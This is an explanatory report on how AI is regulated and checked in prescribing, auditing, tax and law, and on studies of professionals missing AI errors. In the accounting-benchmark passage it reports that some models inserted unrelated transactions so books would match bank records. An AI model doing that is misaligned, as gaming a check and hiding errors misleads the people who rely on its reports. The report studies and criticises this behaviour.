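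Mello also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Doctronic doesn't alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though the renewal appears in Surescripts. Mello criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one, and she now sits on its advisory group for healthcare AI.

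The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own laws, so federal law still applies under the agreement. Software that decides on treatment without a clinician's review does not seem to meet the conditions for exemption from federal device rules, so Doctronic depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce them. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given AI a medical licence, and wants a common standard for deciding when such a system is ready to practise.

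### What has happened since July 2026?

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In August the pilot was still in phase one, so doctors were approving renewals in every class of drugs. Neither the company nor the state appears to have announced a change since. The agreement's 12 months ended in late October, so the pilot needed an extension to continue. The state can grant only one, of up to a year.

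Utah has approved more pilots. In October it let Nolla Health's AI write first-time prescriptions for acne, for patients who pay at least $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors must still review every case (WBAP, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). Two other new pilots cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

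Legion Health raised $17 million in December and plans to start its pilot by the end of the year (Constantin 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). Its AI may renew common antidepressants but not antipsychotics, and it must escalate any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania.

Mello had warned about "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use of AI quickly leads to much wider use. When Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, one of its main assurances was that the AI would not issue new prescriptions. Nine months later, before Doctronic had finished phase one, the state allowed another company's AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. The acne pilot has its own agreement and a doctor still reviews each case, so the state has not dropped a safeguard. But it has expanded the programme without evidence from the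 phases in which the AI acts first and doctors check later.

No other state appears to have approved a similar pilot. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Arizona and Texas, like Utah, have programmes for suspending rules. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

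## What may accountants and auditors hand to AI?

Audit regulators let AI do much of the groundwork of an audit, as long as the firm has tested the tool for that job and a human auditor is responsible for the audit opinion. Britain's regulator describes a case in which AI sorts a company's contracts by risk and nobody checks how it classified each one. Tax practitioners in the United States have much less freedom, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects them to review everything AI drafts.

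### An accepted risk of missing errors

In an audit, an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. The auditor tests selected evidence instead of every transaction, so the opinion gives investors reasonable assurance, not a guarantee.

Nobody could check all of a retailer's 20 million annual sales, and even a full check could miss a well-forged invoice. Auditors therefore plan their work around audit risk, the chance that they approve accounts containing a material misstatement. In the textbook model, audit risk is the chance that such a misstatement gets into the accounts multiplied by the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. If an auditor puts the chance of a material misstatement at 50% and will accept an audit risk of 5%, the tests may miss one at most 10% of the time. Auditing standards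 require auditors to reduce audit risk to a low level but leave the percentages to their judgment.

Auditors can tolerate some errors from an AI tool, whereas lawyers have no such allowance for invented citations. For an auditor, the tool is one more test that sometimes misses things, and what matters is whether all the tests together are good enough. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if using it would still leave less audit risk than the alternatives.

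Suppose a company has 1,000 customer contracts, and 50 contain refund terms that could make its revenue figure wrong. An auditor who reads 60 contracts chosen at random will see about three of the 50. An AI tool that reads all 1,000 and flags 90% of the risky ones would show the auditor 45 and miss five. However, the auditor can infer little about the unflagged contracts from the flagged ones, whereas a random sample also supports conclusions about the 940 contracts nobody read.

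### The American rules on software in audits

The main American rules come from PCAOB (2024), which amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, meaning the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply equally to AI and to simple matching programs.

Suppose such a program compares two million sales with shipping and payment records and lists 9,000 that don't match. According to the order from the SEC, which must approve the PCAOB's standards, the amendments specify the auditor's responsibilities for items that need further investigation. The auditor has to work out whether the 9,000 mismatches point to misstatements or weak controls. An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes, such as finding risky areas and gathering evidence about them, must achieve each purpose. The Federal Register notice also emphasises controls over information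 technology and analysing data in enough detail.

The most contested paragraph concerns information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor, such as an electronic bank statement. The auditor has to evaluate whether this information is reliable, because the company could have altered the file, and even excellent software will give a clean result on an altered file. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, told the PCAOB in a letter that some firms were worried about their ability to comply (CAQ (2025)). The PCAOB has since listed a policy statement on implementing the paragraph among its guidance.

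The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year ends in December, the first audit they cover is the 2026 audit, which will finish in early 2027, so it is too early to know how well they work.

The PCAOB has no rule specifically on generative AI. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports what audit firms, mainly the larger ones, told PCAOB staff. Firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as first drafts of memos. Some did not allow it in audit procedures. Firms with their own tools said that whoever uses one remains responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review the work as diligently as if no AI had been involved. These were the firms' own policies, not PCAOB requirements. Under the PCAOB's older documentation standard, the audit file must still let an experienced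 auditor from outside the engagement understand the work.

### Britain's journal-testing example

A journal is an entry in a company's accounting records, and executives who want to inflate profits often do it with a few false ones. Auditors usually use fixed rules to find suspicious journals, such as flagging any posted at midnight. In the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), an imaginary firm adds an AI tool to flag journals that look unusual compared with the rest.

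The firm also keeps the old rules, because if someone posts to a strange account every week, that becomes normal in the data and the AI may not flag it. The tool combines the rules and the AI to give each journal a score, and the team follows up every journal above a threshold.

The team must also understand why the AI flagged an item. In the example, the AI flags some journals because their values are unusual for their description. The team finds that these values are correct, which suggests the unflagged journals with the same description may be the unusual ones. The unflagged journals turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong description. A team that only cleared the flagged items would have missed the wrong descriptions.

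The FRC also says the firm should document centrally what the tool does, when it is suitable, how the firm tested it, how far users can understand its results, and what training staff receive. Each audit file should record which version the team used, any settings it changed, the data or prompts it entered, and why the tool suited this company. A team can sensibly document less if it checks all of a research tool's output against the cited sources, because it is then relying on the sources. Bar associations mostly ask lawyers to check AI output, and among those whose opinions were compared earlier, only Alabama's also asks for a record of the checking.

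### When a firm may skip checking each item

The FRC published its guidance on generative AI and agents in March 2026. It describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The guidance is mainly for the central technical teams that build tools for audit firms, not individual auditors.

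The FRC accepts that staff may review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and they know how to use it. The American Bar Association takes a similar position, but it counts a lawyer's own past experience with the tool, while the British approach relies on a central team. That team tests the tool for one defined use, including awkward cases and known weaknesses, and may retest it after an update or a change of use.

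Two worked examples show how much the purpose matters. In one, AI summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings to help the auditor spot risks. The auditor must still read the minutes, but can read a year's worth in an afternoon. The imaginary firm in the example considered a more complex system that might make this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could be consistent enough.

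In the other example, AI reads a company's customer contracts and picks out those whose revenue the company is most likely to have recorded wrongly. The auditor tests the selected contracts in detail. Nobody checks whether the AI classified each contract correctly. The auditor only considers whether the selection fits what they know about the company and watches for signs that the tool is going wrong.

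This example requires much more of the firm beforehand than the ABA's example of contract summaries, in which a lawyer need only read a subset of the contracts and find the summaries accurate. The central team separately tests how the tool extracts clauses, how it evaluates risk and how it performs as a whole, using contracts from different sectors and with different wording. Specialists decide how much weight each warning sign gets. The firm can also lower the score at which the tool selects a contract, so that auditors read more contracts and miss fewer risky ones.

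An error also has different consequences for the auditor and the lawyer. If the tool overlooks a risky contract, the auditor loses one chance to test it, but other procedures on revenue may still catch the problem. The buyer's lawyer with the 400 supply contracts has no other procedure, and the client relies directly on the summary. The auditor can therefore justify lighter checking more easily, even with the same software and error rate.

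The FRC leaves the acceptable error rate to professional judgment rather than setting a maximum, and notes that audits give "reasonable, not absolute, assurance". Auditors are used to turning such phrases into numbers, but two firms could certify the same tool at quite different levels of accuracy.

### Agents in an audit

An audit agent might plan its own steps, collect documents, compare them and write a conclusion. The FRC distinguishes a fixed sequence of steps, which is safer, from one the model designs, which is more flexible. The model may misinterpret the goal at the start, or lose it when it compresses earlier notes to save space.

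The suggested remedy is to have a person review the intermediate work or authorise the next step at set control points. The contract tool refers doubtful clauses to a person, which works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty. The imaginary firm therefore tests the tool on deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether it refers them.

Another suggestion is to have one language model review another's work. This can catch slips, but both models may overlook the same thing, as in the debt covenant study.

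The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland reports in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that ultimate responsibility always rests with the human auditor, and that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain accountable to the regulator.

### Do the firms know whether their tools help?

The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve software for use in audits, including data analytics and some machine learning. The firms are BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC.

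All six firms had a process for approving tools before use, though some had not written it down as a formal policy. All tested whether tools produced reliable output, but only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents. Some firms had older tools that had never gone through the formal process. Firms usually reapproved a tool only after a change, and often relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm required reapproval at least every three years.

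None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, but these counts don't show whether the teams found more errors. The FRC encouraged the firms to start measuring the tools' effect on quality.

The information dates from spring and summer 2024, when the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids but not yet to obtain audit evidence. The firms may have improved since. But the 2026 guidance lets firms reduce review based on testing and monitoring, and two years earlier the largest firms had not set up the measurements needed to judge whether such decisions were right.

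Audit quality is hard to measure because an error that an audit misses may surface years later or never. A firm could still hide known errors in old company data and compare how many its teams find with and without the tool.

### The international ethics code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many national accounting bodies adopt. Its *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* apply to any technology and to accountants inside companies as well as those in public practice. Before using a tool's output, an accountant must decide whether doing so is appropriate for the purpose.

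The revised code lists what to weigh:

- the nature of the task and how far the accountant will rely on the output
- whether the accountant, or an available expert, can understand and explain the tool
- whether anyone has tested the tool for this purpose
- past experience with it, and whether its use for the purpose is generally accepted
- how the firm oversees the tool's design, updates and use
- whether the data and decisions that go into it are sound

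This list covers more than any of the bar opinions, and it includes both testing and experience rather than accepting experience as a substitute for testing. But it doesn't rank the factors, so an accountant can't tell from it whether a familiar tool that nobody has tested is acceptable.

### Tax work

Treasury Department Circular 230 contains the rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. On 24 June 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert on how these rules apply to AI. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, the office's main message is that AI should augment professional judgment, not replace it, and that existing duties have not changed.

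Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes the alert. Practitioners must verify facts, citations and calculations, and thoroughly review all AI-created documents and language before delivering them to a client or submitting them to the IRS. Those in charge of a firm need procedures for training staff, protecting data, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside tools. A manager can face discipline for failing, through recklessness or gross incompetence, to take reasonable steps to put adequate procedures in place. Penalties under Circular 230 range from a public reprimand to disbarment from practice before the IRS, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?*.

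Unlike the British audit guidance, the alert has no sliding scale. Part of the reason may be that an auditor gives one opinion on a whole set of accounts, in which errors can cancel out or be too small to matter, while each tax return belongs to one taxpayer. If a firm prepares 1,000 returns and gets 20 wrong, the 980 correct returns don't help the other 20 clients.

The two regulators also treat opaque software differently. According to the IRS office, relying on AI for written advice may be unreasonable if the practitioner can't see how the tool reaches its results. Read strictly, this would rule out relying on any large language model, because nobody can fully trace how one arrives at an answer. The FRC accepts that firms often can't inspect a model's logic and treats this as a reason to consider more testing. The FRC's approach is more practical, though a tax adviser who independently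 verifies the advice satisfies both regulators.

| Source | What someone must review | Who reviews it | What to document |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB amendments, 2024 | The reliability of the data, and the items that need investigation | The audit team and its supervisors | Enough for an experienced outside auditor to follow the work |
| FRC guidance, 2025 and 2026 | An amount that depends on testing, design, training and use | Staff competent to spot errors in that output | Testing and limits centrally; version, inputs and suitability on the audit file |
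| IESBA code | Whether the output is appropriate for the purpose | The accountant who uses it | Left largely to other standards |
| IRS alert, 2026 | All AI-created text, facts, citations and calculations | The tax practitioner | The firm's procedures and its vetting of outside tools |

### The Deloitte refund

Accounting's nearest parallel to the invented court citations is a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients.

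The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references". Neither Deloitte's review nor the department had caught the problem before publication. That October, the department quietly published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service (Fortune).

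Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 (about US$63,000) of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports. That is about 22% of the price and roughly twenty times the median payment in the American cases against lawyers. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, Deloitte did not answer when asked whether AI had caused the errors, and said the matter had been resolved with the client.

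Deloitte and the department said the substance of the report was unaffected. That may be true, but readers had less reason to believe it once they knew nobody had checked the references. Lawyers who cited fake cases for correct statements of law have made the same argument, and at least one judge rejected it.

The report was consulting work, not an audit, so auditing standards did not apply. The refund was a contract settlement, unlike a court sanction, which punishes a named lawyer. A month later, Fortune reported that a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada also contained fabricated research.

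Both reports were public, and anyone could look up their references, but audit files are confidential. If an AI tool invented a supporting document in an audit, Rudge could not have found it, and probably only the firm's own review or a regulator's inspection would catch the error. The small number of known AI failures in audits is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

### How well does AI do accounting work?

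In TaxCalcBench, a 2025 test of AI working alone, the software company Column Tax gave leading models all the information needed to complete 51 simplified federal income tax returns. The best model got fewer than a third completely right. The models misread tax tables, made calculation errors and wrongly decided whether taxpayers qualified for certain benefits.

Under the strict scoring, a return that was a few dollars off because of the wrong row in a tax table failed just like one that wrongly claimed a large credit. A preparer could avoid the first type of error by letting ordinary tax software do the arithmetic, but judging who qualifies for a credit is harder to hand over to such software.

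The accounting software company Penrose tested whether models could close the books of a real software business, month by month for a year. Closing the books means recording the month's transactions, matching them to bank records and producing final balances. The strongest models' balances were within about 5% of an accountant's in the first months, but differed by more than 15% later in the year. Some models stopped before finishing a single month. When the books didn't match the bank records, some inserted unrelated transactions to make the check pass.

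That last behaviour is the most worrying for a reviewer, because accountants normally detect mistakes by checking the books against bank records. Matching totals give a reviewer good reason to trust a human bookkeeper's work, but much less reason to trust the work of a system that treats agreement as the goal. The models in both tests are now several generations old, and current ones probably do better.

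The best-known field study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), describes accountants working with AI. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and spent about 8.5% less of their time on data entry. Firms that used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail.

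These are large gains, but people who choose to use AI may already be faster or better organised, so the survey can't show that AI caused the whole difference. Speed and detail also don't guarantee accuracy, and a ledger with more categories is more misleading if entries are in the wrong ones. The study supports giving data entry to AI with an accountant reviewing it, but provides little evidence about what would happen without that review.

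### Why a small bookkeeping error grows

Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake stays in the books while new ones join it.

Suppose a shop sells £100,000 of goods a month by card, and the card company keeps a 3% fee and pays out £97,000. The bookkeeper should record the £3,000 fee as an expense, but an AI system records it as money customers still owe. In January the error is £3,000, which a busy reviewer might let pass. By December the books show £36,000 that nobody owes, and the year's profit is too high by the same amount. If the shop's true profit was £300,000, the accounts overstate it by 12%.

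Errors can also compound. A model that bases new entries on earlier ones will have more examples of its own mistake to copy every month. If it then alters another account to make the totals agree, a person has to correct two errors.

Some errors cancel out by the end of the year. If the AI records a full year's insurance of £12,000 as a January expense, January's profit is £11,000 too low, but the figure for the whole year is right. So one month's accuracy score is a poor guide to the accuracy of the year-end accounts.

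A bookkeeper who compares the balances with the card company's statement each month would stop the first error at £3,000. Checking the same amount of work once a year would leave eleven more months of wrong figures, which managers may already have used to set prices or apply for a loan. The FRC similarly recommends reviewing agents' work early in the process, because errors multiply and may force a team to repeat the whole workflow.

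### Which of the seven criteria accounting uses

Accounting uses all seven, and the FRC connects them more closely than the bar associations do. Stakes come first, and an auditor decides how much faulty output to tolerate based on how much risk it adds to the whole audit. The same tool can therefore need more review at one company than at another.

An AI tool's track record counts for more in accounting and auditing than in law, and it has to come from structured testing. But when the UK's Financial Reporting Council last looked, firms tested whether a tool worked without measuring whether it improved audits. The same testing determines which kinds of tool are acceptable, because firms approve a tool for a specific use, not because its maker designed it for accountants.

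The British guidance explicitly considers both ease of checking and autonomy. The FRC gives the chance that reviewers may not reliably spot faulty output as a reason for stricter control over how staff use a tool. It also links more freedom for the model to more risk, and describes people stepping in at chosen points. The usual limit on the kind of task AI may do is professional judgment. The IRS office wants qualified professionals to make final decisions (WICPA (2026)), while the British contract example lets AI make thousands of small risk judgments that feed into the auditor's own.

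A human is always accountable, but in a large audit firm that person has rarely chosen or tested the tool. The partner who signs the audit opinion relies on a central team's approval of the tool, much as a family doctor relies on the maker of an eye-screening system. The partner can still check that the tool suits the company being audited and that its results make sense, which is roughly what the FRC asks of the audit team.

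## How well do professionals catch AI's mistakes?

In experiments, professionals miss many of the errors that researchers plant in AI output, and bad advice can make them less accurate than working alone. Experience helps, but even very experienced specialists sometimes follow wrong suggestions. Most of this evidence comes from medicine. The rules for lawyers and auditors rely just as heavily on human checks, but researchers have rarely measured how well those checks work.

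### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had simulated the AI that supposedly made the suggestions, but the radiologists thought it was a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The results are given in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

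| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did with incorrect suggestions than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

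Training professionals in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

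The doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Three of their six cases came with sound advice, so most of the drop probably came from the other three, where it may have been closer to 28 points.

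In another 2025 study, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited (Epocrates). Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were waiting for the replies.

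Experience sometimes protects professionals from being misled by AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, and the mammography experiment showed that experts can be misled too. Even so, a firm that has its most junior staff review AI's work is probably choosing the people most likely to be swayed.

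### Lawyers, auditors and people who supervise agents

Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how severe the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. The existing studies of legal AI measure only how often it fails. Nobody has run a legal equivalent of the experiment with the 18 patient messages, so nobody knows whether a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief catches 30% of the errors or 90%.

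In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One read the cases that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools cited and found that the tools often misdescribed them. But interviews can only capture the errors that lawyers eventually noticed.

Auditors have little evidence either. When the regulator reviewed Britain's largest audit firms, they were not measuring how their tools affected audit quality, so they were unlikely to know how often staff caught a tool's mistakes.

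The best evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants worked with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes delivered code with a silent defect. When participants missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In a law firm, a document search that stops with an error message has failed visibly. If the search finishes normally but skips a folder, the defect is silent, and a lawyer would not find it through a generic check such as confirming that ten of the results are relevant.

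### Why reviewers miss errors

A confused junior often writes a confused memo, which warns the supervisor, but a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a test of three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, including a change in the statute. Meta AI, whose stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, gave wrong answers with high confidence in 31.7% of the cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

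Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 100, and a doctor who reviews 40 replies a day catches 30% of these mistakes. The doctor will notice one about every eight working days, and may conclude that the system makes a serious mistake only once in about 330 replies and needs less checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how such a mistaken belief affected an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The task is close to an auditor's, but the reviewer was a model with explicit instructions about costs, so people might behave differently.

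The medical experiments may overstate how well doctors catch AI's mistakes in practice, because the researchers planted errors in 22% to 50% of the advice, not counting the ten correct mammogram suggestions at the start. A doctor who sees one bad draft a week has less reason to stay alert than one who sees four in 18. But doctors have a stronger reason to be careful with real patients, so the net effect is uncertain.

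Time pressure can lead professionals to skim AI's work instead of checking it. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers who filed bad citations were telling courts that they had lacked the time to check them. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at timesheets will reward the second analyst. The medical experiments above were not designed to isolate time pressure, so the size of its effect is unknown.

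Finally, a reviewer who didn't do the work may lack the knowledge to judge it. Suppose a client moved to another state in May, but AI prepares a tax return for only one state. An accountant who had interviewed the client would remember the move. One who only reviews the finished return sees a complete, consistent document with no sign of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check independently. Professions need people to defer less in those cases, because that is where plausible errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

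### When human and AI together do worse than AI alone

A human check can also remove correct answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for doctors with the AI and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, and so about 14 points higher than the doctors using it.

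Review can make results less accurate. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects three of the ten errors but wrongly changes nine of the 90 correct answers. The score falls from 90 to 84. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, and a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix.

However, written cases give the model the relevant facts in tidy form, which a real patient does not. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites somewhat better results elsewhere, including a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors get AI training or work with the model more collaboratively.

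People can trust AI too little or too much, depending on the task. Lijo recounts an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task that researchers had chosen because the model did it badly. The consultants finished faster than colleagues without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The doctors in the 2024 trial had the opposite problem, failing to benefit from a model that was better than they were. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would have helped the consultants but might have made the doctors even less accurate.

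### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need practice at the work they review, and AI may take that practice away. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used.

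The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after AI was introduced. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

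The study is observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the drop. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, included more men and had somewhat different reasons for the examination. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for things they had not recorded, such as a busier schedule. A comparison with centres that had no AI in the same months would have been more convincing. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and cancers were too rare to compare.

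Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a marker on the screen and looked less carefully when none appeared. If so, their attention might recover faster than a lost skill would, but patients examined in the meantime would still be at risk.

The result doesn't show that patients are worse off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use. The danger comes when the AI is off or misses something, because the doctor is then the only safeguard. Law and accounting may have a slower version of this problem. Many juniors learn to recognise a strange contract clause or odd ledger entry by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and if AI does that reading, they may become supervisors without having learned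 what to look for.

### Can checking cost as much as AI saves?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. Yuvaraj reasons that AI output has no reliable connection to reality, and that lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court. The more work AI does, the more a lawyer must verify by hand, which uses up the time saved. Yuvaraj bases this argument on lawyers' duties and court cases, not timing data, and presents it as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

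Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practising lawyer, objects that checking is not new work, since lawyers already verify junior memos and expert reports. It argues that a first draft of perhaps 60% quality still saves time because editing is faster than writing from nothing. It adds that nobody has shown that checking cases found by AI takes longer than checking cases found other ways. A commenter with more than three decades in practice answered that a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and ordinary legal databases don't cause.

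Timing data supports part of each position, because checking and repairs take up most of the time AI is advertised to save, but not all of it. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, considers a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand if necessary. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the speedup for GPT-5 after review and repairs was only 1.12 to 1.39 times, which saves 11% to 28% of the expert's time. Even if the model never made a mistake, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

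AI saves less time on patient messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports savings of about 20 seconds per message, which the effort of reviewing drafts may offset. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system had drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations and warns that correcting AI's errors can take up doctors' time.

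These figures are hard to interpret without error rates, because a doctor who sends a faulty draft unedited also saves time. Lijo proposes calculating a break-even time for fixing an error, which is the average time a tool saves per task divided by the increase in the share of finished tasks that contain an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even time is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worthwhile only if the average error takes less than ten hours to fix. A wrong date in an internal memo would probably take far less time than that to deal with, but an invented citation that leads to a sanctions hearing would probably take more.

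### Making the check cheaper or better

Linking each statement to the exact passage that supports it makes verification faster, and Lijo's mathematical model implies that this may matter more than improving the AI. In the model, workers who have an accurate idea of the AI's error rate check less when the AI is more accurate, so they work faster but miss about the same share of errors. Easier checking reduces both the errors they miss and the total time, including time spent fixing errors later. This prediction still needs to be tested on people.

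An AI's explanation can't replace a source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A clearer display may have a similar drawback. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people review an agent's work. An interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

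Automatic citation checkers work better, but they still miss errors and raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and tested several checkers on them. Their GPT-5 system found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. The GPT-5 system suits a lawyer who will follow up every flag, while one who would soon start ignoring false alarms may be better off with Claude Code.

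Some false alarms come from gaps in the data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, could not find, and the GPT-5 system wrongly flagged a quarter of them. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. These tools therefore work best as a first pass.

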